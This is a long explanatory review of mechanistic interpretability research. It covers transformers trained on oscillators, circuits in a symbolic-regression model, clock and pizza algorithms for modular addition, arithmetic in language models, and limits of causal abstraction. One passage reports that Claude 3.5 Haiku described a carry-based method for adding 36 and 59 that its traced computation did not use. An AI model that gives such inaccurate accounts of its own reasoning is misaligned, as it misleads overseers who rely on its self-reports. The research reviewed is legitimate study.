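The closest real experiment is the main part of Kantamneni and colleagues' study. They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers, on 5,000 simulated undamped oscillators. Each network receives a series of up to 65 positions and velocities and predicts the next pair. It isn't given w or Δt, so it has to infer what it needs from the series.

The researchers considered three numerical methods. All three use a matrix A, which turns the current position and velocity into their rates of change:

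- *Linear multistep*: combine several past states and their rates of change, using fixed weights. The intermediate is AΔt.
- *Taylor expansion*: add up terms containing successive powers of AΔt. The researchers looked for the third power, (AΔt)³.
- *Matrix exponential*: multiply the current state by e^(AΔt). This is the matrix method from the example above, and it is exact for any time step.

They applied the four criteria to each method, and repeated the analysis for *underdamped* oscillators, whose swings gradually die away. In each cell, the first number is for undamped oscillators and the second is for underdamped ones:

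| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the intermediate (R², best result) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Share of variation in activations explained (best result) | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

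For the last row, the researchers predicted a layer's activations from the intermediate alone, replaced the real activations with these predictions, and checked whether the network could still predict the motion. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks did better than guessing, and the errors were about a tenth as large as with the other methods.

They also recalculated the intermediates for a different time step or frequency, inserted the resulting activations, and checked whether the network's predictions matched the new value. They show this test for two networks, and the matrix exponential again did best. One of these networks was the one whose activations the other two methods had explained best.

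Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, and suspect that they use nothing else. The other two methods still score fairly well on the first three criteria. The researchers attribute this to the mathematical connection between the methods, since e^(AΔt) is a sum of powers of AΔt. To check this, they made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. Probes for the other two methods' intermediates scored about as well on these as on the real networks. This shows that a probe can easily find the intermediate of a method that a network doesn't use.

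The evidence favours the matrix exponential over the other two candidates, but it has several weaknesses. Beating guessing is a weak test, and each of the methods that the researchers reject also passed it in 11 of the 25 networks. The difference in error size is better evidence than the number of successes.

The list of candidates is also short. It leaves out the two-step rule, which doesn't count as a linear multistep method because its coefficient, 2cos(wΔt), varies with the oscillator, while a linear multistep method uses fixed weights. The researchers argue that the matrix exponential makes sense because the other two candidates are accurate only for small time steps, and many time steps in the data are large. But the two-step rule is exact for any time step and works for both positions and velocities. Its coefficient is also twice one of the entries in e^(AΔt), so a network that used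 the rule would show some of the same signs as one that used the matrix exponential.

The test with altered time steps is the most valuable part of the study because it could rule out the two-step rule. As in the worked example, it changes the intermediate without changing the past states. However, the researchers compared the matrix exponential only with their other two candidates and with always predicting the average. They left out the textbook solution in sines and cosines because they thought a transformer was unlikely to use it. They also acknowledge that the networks may combine the matrix exponential with other methods.

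The case is much weaker for underdamped oscillators. All three intermediates together explain less than a quarter of the variation in activations, and the researchers suspect that the networks may use a method they didn't consider. Transformers trained on underdamped oscillators could also predict overdamped ones, which return to rest without swinging. The researchers take this as a sign of a numerical method that covers both cases, because the textbook formulas for the two look different. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't favour the matrix exponential in particular, because a two-step rule with two coefficients also covers both cases.

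All the networks were small, with a single attention head, and the data had no noise. But this study is a more direct test of whether a network uses an equation than Liu and colleagues' work on orbits, which relied on probes for its evidence of forces and ellipses.

### Which parts of a network write "sin"?

Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied NeSymReS, a transformer that itself performs symbolic regression. It reads a set of data points and writes a formula one symbol at a time. They wanted to find which set of its components, called a *circuit*, causes it to write a given symbol, such as "sin".

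They tested components by *patching*, which means overwriting a component's activations during a run. *Mean patching* inserts the component's average activations over 1,000 equations. *Resample patching* inserts its activations from versions of the same input with a different operator in place of the one under study. Their search program, PATCHES, searches for the smallest set of components that preserves the network's performance when all the others are patched.

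A correct circuit had to meet three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit alone performs within 10 percentage points of the full network. This is behavioural faithfulness in the terms used here.
- *Completeness*: if the researchers patch the circuit and leave the rest alone, performance falls to 25% or less.
- *Minimality*: removing any single component from the circuit causes a substantial loss.

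One circuit for sine has 57 components. With only this circuit intact, the network ranked "sin" among its top three choices in every test case, as the full network did. When the circuit was patched instead, "sin" was never in the top three. Of the 28 circuits, 13 met all three criteria.

The patching caused many of the failures. For addition, the correct symbol stayed in the top three 99% of the time even after every component was resample-patched, probably because addition is so common in the training data that the network outputs it by default. No circuit can pass the completeness test if patching the whole network doesn't stop the behaviour. Van Breda and Acar recommend checking this first and generally prefer mean patching.

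Their comparison with probes supports using interventions. They trained probes on ten random components inside each circuit and ten outside it. The probes were usually more accurate inside, but the difference was rarely statistically significant, and accuracy outside was still high. A researcher who relied on probes would therefore have selected many components that the network can do without. Ranking components by the effect of patching each one alone didn't work well either. When they restored components in that order for sine, the first 50 brought no improvement.

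The circuits include between 40% and 78% of the network, so they don't narrow the search much. One circuit for logarithms ranks the correct symbol first in 66% of cases, compared with 31% for the full network. Van Breda and Acar accept this circuit as correct, although a difference that large should fail the faithfulness test by their own definition. More importantly, the study identifies which parts the network needs to write "sin", but not what any of them computes or how the network recognises a sine wave in the data.

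### From a part that matters to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between *causal relevance* and *causal role*. A component is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its role is the operation it performs. Their paper draws on the history of neuroscience to set out five inferences that researchers often make too quickly. The right-hand column below applies each one to an oscillator network:

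| Inference | Evidence needed in an oscillator network |
|---|---|
| This is the right kind of unit to study | Compare single neurons, combinations of neurons and whole layers as places where the coefficients might be |
| The network uses what a probe can read | Remove cos(wΔt) and see whether the predictions get worse |
| The quantity plays a particular role | Insert the coefficients for w = 2 and see whether the output is −1 or −2 |
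| The parts work together as proposed | Change the part that estimates w, and check that the coefficients change and that the predictions follow from them |
| The account holds more generally | Repeat the tests on networks with other sizes and other starting weights |

They add that each inference also depends on how researchers take their measurements, as the different results from mean and resample patching show.

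Interventions can mislead because the measured effect depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as on what the altered part normally does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, which makes the region look more essential than it is. In neural networks, removing an attention head can make the head look less important than it is, because later components partly compensate.

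Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a network as a source of hypotheses about the domain, which need independent evidence. They also say that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from results, but this understates what causal abstraction can establish. If a program has several variables and interchange interventions confirm all of them, the result covers the second, third and fourth rows of the table. It doesn't cover the first or last row, because researchers still have to choose which units to match with the program's variables, and a match in one network doesn't guarantee a match in another.

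## Can networks that give the same answers reach them in different ways?

When a network trained on orbits predicts forces badly, it can be hard to tell how much of the error comes from the network and how much from the data. Arithmetic is a cleaner test because we know its rules completely. If two networks get the same correct sums by different methods, the difference must come from the networks.

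### Adding by rotation

In *modular addition*, the count starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. They add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a network that adds in this way. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of the others right. It answered the training pairs correctly both before and after this change, but used a different method.

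The later method places the numbers on a circle. One step along the number line is k/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency, so the angle for a number a is wa, with w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

1. It converts a and b into points on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It multiplies their coordinates to get the point for a + b, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
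3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high is off by 8 × 14 = 112 steps, one short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer's total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

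Nanda and colleagues found directions in the network's activations where the sines and cosines of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variation. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the cosines in step 3 cut its loss (the error that training minimises) on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies left the network doing no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

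### Adding by averaging

A network can also use the circle without multiplying, by finding the midpoint between two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of a straight line from 8 to 6 is in the direction of 7 o'clock from the centre, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 o'clock has its midpoint on the line between 1 and 7, and doubling either 1 or 7 gives 2 o'clock.

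Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found this method in a transformer trained on addition mod 59. They call it the *pizza* algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and call the rotation method the *clock* algorithm. The pizza algorithm works as follows:

1. Convert a and b into points on the circle, as the clock algorithm does.
2. Average the two points.
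3. Double the angle of the result. A network can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Give each possible answer c a score of about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c), and pick the highest.

Ordinary neurons can easily compute an absolute value, since each passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying two inputs is harder for them, but a transformer can do it through *attention*, which sets how much each position in the input contributes to another. In the pizza network, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that every position always counted equally.

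The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. For four sums that equal 2 on a 12-hour clock, a single circle gives the correct answer these scores:

| Sum | Clock algorithm | Pizza algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

On the clock, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, and so are 11 and 5, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre. The pizza algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two sums, although 10 + 4 is 2 and 11 + 5 is 4. Using more circles solves the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to one circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right, compared with 100% with six circles.

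They propose two measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the representation of a and in that of b. An average responds equally to both. A product doesn't, since the effect of changing one factor depends on the size of the other.
- *Distance irrelevance* takes the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, and divides it by the variation among all pairs. It is low if the score depends mostly on the distance between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts.

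| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

With the pizza network restricted to one of its main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Both networks answer every sum correctly, but they differ in distance irrelevance, which is calculated only from the scores they give to possible answers. The clock formula is therefore behaviourally faithful to the pizza network if "output" means the chosen number, but not if it means all 59 scores.

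Small changes in design determined which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues varied attention from fixed to fully adjustable, and found that networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a point that depended on their width. Some networks seemed to mix the two, and many used neither in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those methods for later work.

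### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (May 2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that both are versions of one scheme. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency acts like an approximate remainder, favouring a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. Only the correct answer is in every group.

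McCracken and colleagues tested clock, pizza and simpler networks with one to four layers. In many of them, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. The scheme is deliberately abstract. They compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the waves. The scheme therefore describes both algorithms but doesn't show that they are the same.

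In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further, arguing in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two kinds of network run the same algorithm and that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the values entering the neurons after the attention step in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a clock network, these points should lie on the rim of a circle. Instead, they filled a disc, as midpoints do, in both published networks and in most of the networks that the researchers trained themselves.

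This is good evidence that the published clock network doesn't do a pure rotation at that step, but it doesn't establish that the two networks compute in the same way. Gradient symmetricity would be 100% if an output depended only on the average of a and b, and the clock network's was 33%. On the newer paper's measure of the difference between groups of networks, those with fixed and adjustable attention differ by 0.21 in distance irrelevance but by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, which the paper labels a very strong difference.

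Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also include networks that keep the angles of a and b separate in the first layer. In such a network, a researcher could change the angle for a without changing the angle for b, whereas in a network that averages the two angles, the researcher could change only their midpoint. If methods with different intermediate values count as different methods, these two networks use different methods, even if one scheme describes both.

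Pizza-like scores do not seem to be universal either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network tested on addition mod 31. These values rule out the pizza formula for the networks' scores but do not prove that the networks rotate, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found high values in networks that keep the two angles separate. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also shows that a good fit can be misleading. The clock's waves explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores made with the pizza formula, and the pizza's waves explained the same share in artificial clock scores.

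Even two networks with the same design and training data may use different circles. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses. For addition mod 113, many other sets of five frequencies would work as well as 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, which is full of explanations of how people do it. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that run in parallel:

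- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "about 36" and "about 60" to get "about 92".
- The other path fixes the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", like an entry in a memorised addition table.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. When they traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. So the reply, like "it multiplies x by itself", is true of the domain but misreports the network's computation. It is also highly plausible, since most readers learned to add that way at school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training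 separately shaped how it adds.

The tracing uses a more readable substitute for the model that reproduces the original imperfectly, and the researchers say it gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The evidence that the model uses the two paths is stronger than the evidence that it never uses a carry, because a carry could happen in a part of the model that the tracing missed.

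An intervention supports the last-digit path. The same feature for "6 plus 9" is active when the model completes the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so the correct year is 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. The model was using the table entry to produce the last digit of the year, although the text contained no explicit addition problem.

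This experiment tested one sum in one model, which answered without written working. If a model writes out each column before it answers, the carry it writes down may well affect the result. Stronger models have appeared since, and we can't tell from this experiment whether their reports are any more accurate.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Researchers have also given different accounts of addition in the same open models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics", each a simple rule in a single neuron. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers, and the correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many rules add to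 it.

They first found a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. With everything outside it set to average values, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on their measure. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for high performance. The researchers classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics, but their rule was fairly generous. A neuron counted if the prompts that activated it most strongly had more than 60% overlap with the expected prompts.

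Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B use the clock algorithm. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. In these models, the activations for a number fit a *helix*, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit.

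To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted activations for the right one. Inserting the real activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 on average, compared with 7.21 for activations rebuilt from the helix and 3.09 for activations rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms. In their account, attention heads bring the helices for a and b together, and later layers turn them into a helix for a + b and read the answer from it.

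Kantamneni and Tegmark take a helix for a + b as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock algorithm. But the pizza algorithm also ends with a point at the angle for a + b, though at a different distance from the origin. The helix is therefore strong evidence of how the models represent the sum but weaker evidence of how they compute it. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled individual components and neurons only in GPT-J.

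The two accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. The activity of a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be described as following a simple rule or as a wave with period 10, though this doesn't settle whether both descriptions can be right. Other studies don't fit neatly under either label. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and argues that language models do more than apply heuristics. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes could read carries from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, but this doesn't show that the model uses them.

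### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February. A model could also get February by rotating six steps around a circle of 12 months, and Llama-3.1-8B might be expected to do this because its activations for the names of the months lie on a circle.

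The main evidence comes from interchange interventions. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying activations from the August question into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14. If the model had added modulo 12, the copied activations would have encoded only "February", not whether the sum was 2 or 14. The model gave the inserted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

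The intermediate sum also explains some of the model's mistakes. The model can't reliably say what month is twenty months after October, but copying its activations from that question into an ordinary sum often produces 30, which is 20 plus 10 for October. Across the month questions the model got wrong, these interventions produced the correct sum 63% of the time. So the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the total into a month.

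The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, help add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. They fall into groups that handle different periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, but no group has a period of 12 for the months or 7 for the days of the week. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to calling this a single mechanism, because several computations together produce the answer.

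The study by Feucht and colleagues is recent, but the model it examines, Llama-3.1-8B, dates from 2024, and the other language models described here came out between 2021 and 2024. Today's leading models may add differently. We would have to look inside them to find out, because we could know everything about the calendar and still not know whether a model uses a 12-month dial or computes a sum such as 14.

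## Is there one correct account of what a network computes?

Asking whether a model finds the month with a 12-month dial or by computing 14 assumes there is a fact of the matter. In one sense there always is, because anyone can print the full trace of the network's arithmetic. But people want short accounts, and several for the same network might pass every test researchers use. If so, passing the tests doesn't show that an account is the only correct one.

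### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations is to compute "x or y" and "x and y", then check whether only the first is true. Another is to compute "x but not y" and "y but not x", then check whether either is true.

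The researchers tried two common strategies:

- *Circuit first*: find a part of the network that still computes XOR after everything else is deleted, then assign a logical operation to each of its neurons in a way that fits the activations.
- *Algorithm first*: start with a formula for XOR, then look for groups of neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions.

Starting with circuits, they found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting with algorithms, they tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. They call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

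The larger total comes from weaker tests. A circuit passes if it gives the right outputs, which is only behavioural faithfulness, and an interpretation passes if it fits the activations, with no intervention required. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a neuron holds x + y. The neuron computes "x or y" if we count every value above 0 as "true", and "x and y" if we count only 2 as "true". Either reading can pass if it also fits the neighbouring neurons. The better description is that the neuron adds, but the search couldn't return it because it allowed only logical operations.

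The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed interchange interventions, but XOR makes this an easy test. Ignoring noise in the data, there are only 16 pairs of inputs to copy activations between, each with a yes-or-no result, while the network that adds three digits has a million pairs.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on other small networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four operations. Networks that perform more tasks may therefore have fewer competing explanations.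 However, in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Several circuits in one language model

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the same in language models. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some circuits with little in common must add up to nearly the same result. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, the small difference between their results doesn't change the prediction. This argument is about outputs, so it shows that behavioural faithfulness can't single out one circuit.

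*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of neurons within selected groups in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from another input led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

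Two tests can correctly identify different components of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits in which every part of a chain must work. Putting corrupted activations into any one part spoils the answer, so this test finds the whole chain. Putting correct activations into a corrupted run repairs the answer only when they go into the last part, so this test finds only that part.

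In other cases the circuits work differently. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), for example, were not functionally interchangeable. Counting circuits therefore doesn't show how many mechanisms there are, and researchers have to compare what the circuits do.

### A map that does the network's work

Interchange interventions depend on a map between an algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Researchers usually choose simple maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map, however complicated.

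Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test trivial. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
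- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The network that adds three digits shows how the proof works. Copying the intermediate sum S from (4, 6, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should give 13 if S is x + y but 16 if it is y + z. A flexible enough map can make the same network pass for both:

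1. The activations identify the input, so the map can recode them as two numbers, each of which encodes all three digits. One number is labelled "S" and the other "the rest".
2. In an ordinary run, both numbers encode the same input, so x + y and y + z can both be calculated from the number labelled "S".
3. The intervention takes S from (4, 6, 9) and leaves the rest at (1, 2, 3). This mixture never occurs in an ordinary run, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations it stands for.
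4. To support x + y, they choose activations that make the network output 13. To support y + z, they choose activations that make it output 16.

There are always enough unused activations to choose from, because there are uncountably many possible activations and only countably many mixtures. The network passes the test every time, even though the map does the addition.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, recording whether the giver was the first or second person named. The researchers tested four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a complex enough map, the algorithm matched all four models perfectly when their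 weights were still random.

A network with random weights has no method for choosing the right name, so a perfect score can't be evidence that it uses one. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar failures with probes and other methods. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing explanations against explicit alternatives, and a network with random weights is an obvious one to include.

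### Should the map be linear?

The proof doesn't hold if the map is restricted. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps, such as rotations, when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant quantities linearly. With a linear map, the algorithm came close to a perfect match with the 410-million-weight model only once the model was fully trained. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that don't magnify activations.

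But a network may encode something non-linearly, and then a linear map will miss it. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no example in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such codes. Language models represent months as points on a circle, but a linear map can pick out the plane containing the circle, so this is not a clear example.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed on some harder tasks, while more flexible linear maps increased the risk of these false pathways.

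Testing the map on new kinds of input is another useful check. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on ordinary held-out examples but had low accuracy when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from some inputs and apply it to others.

### Could an account match every layer by luck?

Another reply is to require a match throughout the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this with a version of the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in successful scientific theories. If a theory were far from the truth, its accurate predictions would be a miracle. Similarly, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions for representation under interventions, it would be very surprising if the explanation were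 badly wrong. (They also use the argument to infer facts about the world from a network's success, which is a separate step.)

This is a good argument against coincidence. The account in which the ten-layer network adds odd numbers predicts 100 activations, one for each combination of layer and input, and nobody would get them all right by guessing. But an account can succeed without luck and still be false. Sutter and colleagues' maps succeeded because the researchers trained them to. The account in which layer k computes k times k also matches every activation, and only an intervention shows that it is false, so the condition about interventions is essential.

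Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", their term for the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure. The luck argument supports the claim that a successful account is roughly right, but more than one account can be successful, so the argument doesn't establish uniqueness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation matches the network's mechanism.

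### Explanatory virtues

Researchers have already had to choose between conflicting accounts. Two teams studied the same model of group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue for choosing by *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include:

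- *Accuracy*: the probability that the explanation gives to the data used to develop it.
- *Fruitfulness*: the probability that it gives to new data.
- *Unification*: how much better it predicts observations together than one at a time.
- *Simplicity*: how few things it proposes, how briefly someone can state it, or how short a program can generate it.
- *Being hard to vary*: no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity, which they write as log(accuracy) − complexity.

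Of these, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations.

Which account is simpler can depend on the measure of simplicity. "It looks up the square in a table" involves only one thing, a table, but stating it in full requires listing every entry. "It adds odd numbers" involves more steps but can be stated in one line, however many squares the network covers.

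Simplicity counts against the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof. For the three-digit network, such a map needs either a table with 999,000 entries, one for each mixture of two different inputs, or its own copy of the addition. Either makes the account much longer than one that just identifies the neurons holding x + y. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a rival because it has one more node, and simplicity wasn't enough to select one explanation in their experiments. Sternberg's memory experiment also suggested that the real procedure may not be the most economical one. Fruitfulness is a better guide, as long as the new data include interventions that nobody had tried when the explanation was written.

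### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis and colleagues treat the choice between explanations as an optimisation problem. They prefer the explanation with the shortest description among those that pass their component-by-component test of faithfulness.

They also allow researchers to rewrite the network before explaining it. For example, a network that identifies both an animal and its colour might mix the two tasks in the same components, and a rewritten version could separate them. The cost of an explanation then has two parts:

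total cost = (length of the description of the components and their connections) + (difficulty of relating the components to human concepts)

Under their *parsimony criterion*, rewriting the explanation improves it only if this shortens the description by at least as much as it increases the difficulty of understanding it. They expect that shorter descriptions will usually also be easier to understand. This relies on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour.

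In its strict form, the method preserves what each original component computes, so a rewritten squaring network would still add odd numbers. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues require only that the whole network's outputs stay nearly the same. This relaxed version would let someone replace all ten layers with x·x, so researchers would still have to check the rewritten network against the original's intermediate values. The difficulty term also depends on the reader, so a physicist and a programmer could prefer different explanations of the same network. Gauderis and colleagues leave developing practical tools to future work.

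### When do two accounts conflict?

Some accounts differ only in their level of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision. The right scale depends on the purpose, since a safety guarantee requires more detail than rough steering of the network.

For example, when the ten-layer network squares 7, the running sum is 25 after five layers. Layers 6 and 7 then add 11 and 13 to reach 49. Here are three accounts of the network:

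- *Fine*: each layer up to layer x adds the next odd number.
- *Coarse*: the first five layers produce a running sum, and the last five add whatever is needed to get from there to x².
- *Rival*: the first five layers produce a running sum, but the last five ignore it and calculate x² from scratch.

| Test with x = 7 | Fine | Coarse | Rival | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
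| Change 25 to 30 after layer 5 | 54 | 54 | 49 | 54 |
| Change 36 to 40 after layer 6 | 53 | no prediction | no prediction | 53 |

(In the coarse account, the amount to add depends only on x, so it is still 24 after the change from 25 to 30.)

The fine and coarse accounts are both true. The coarse one leaves out what happens between layers 5 and 10 but doesn't contradict the fine one. The rival account is no more detailed than the coarse one, but it is false, and its level of detail doesn't change that. Similarly, one abstract scheme can be true of both the clock and pizza networks even though their finer steps differ.

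Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations of networks to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison fits accounts that agree under every intervention. For example, someone could describe the squaring network using twice the running sum instead of the sum itself, and each change to one would correspond to a change in the other. The comparison doesn't fit the rival account, which makes a different prediction.

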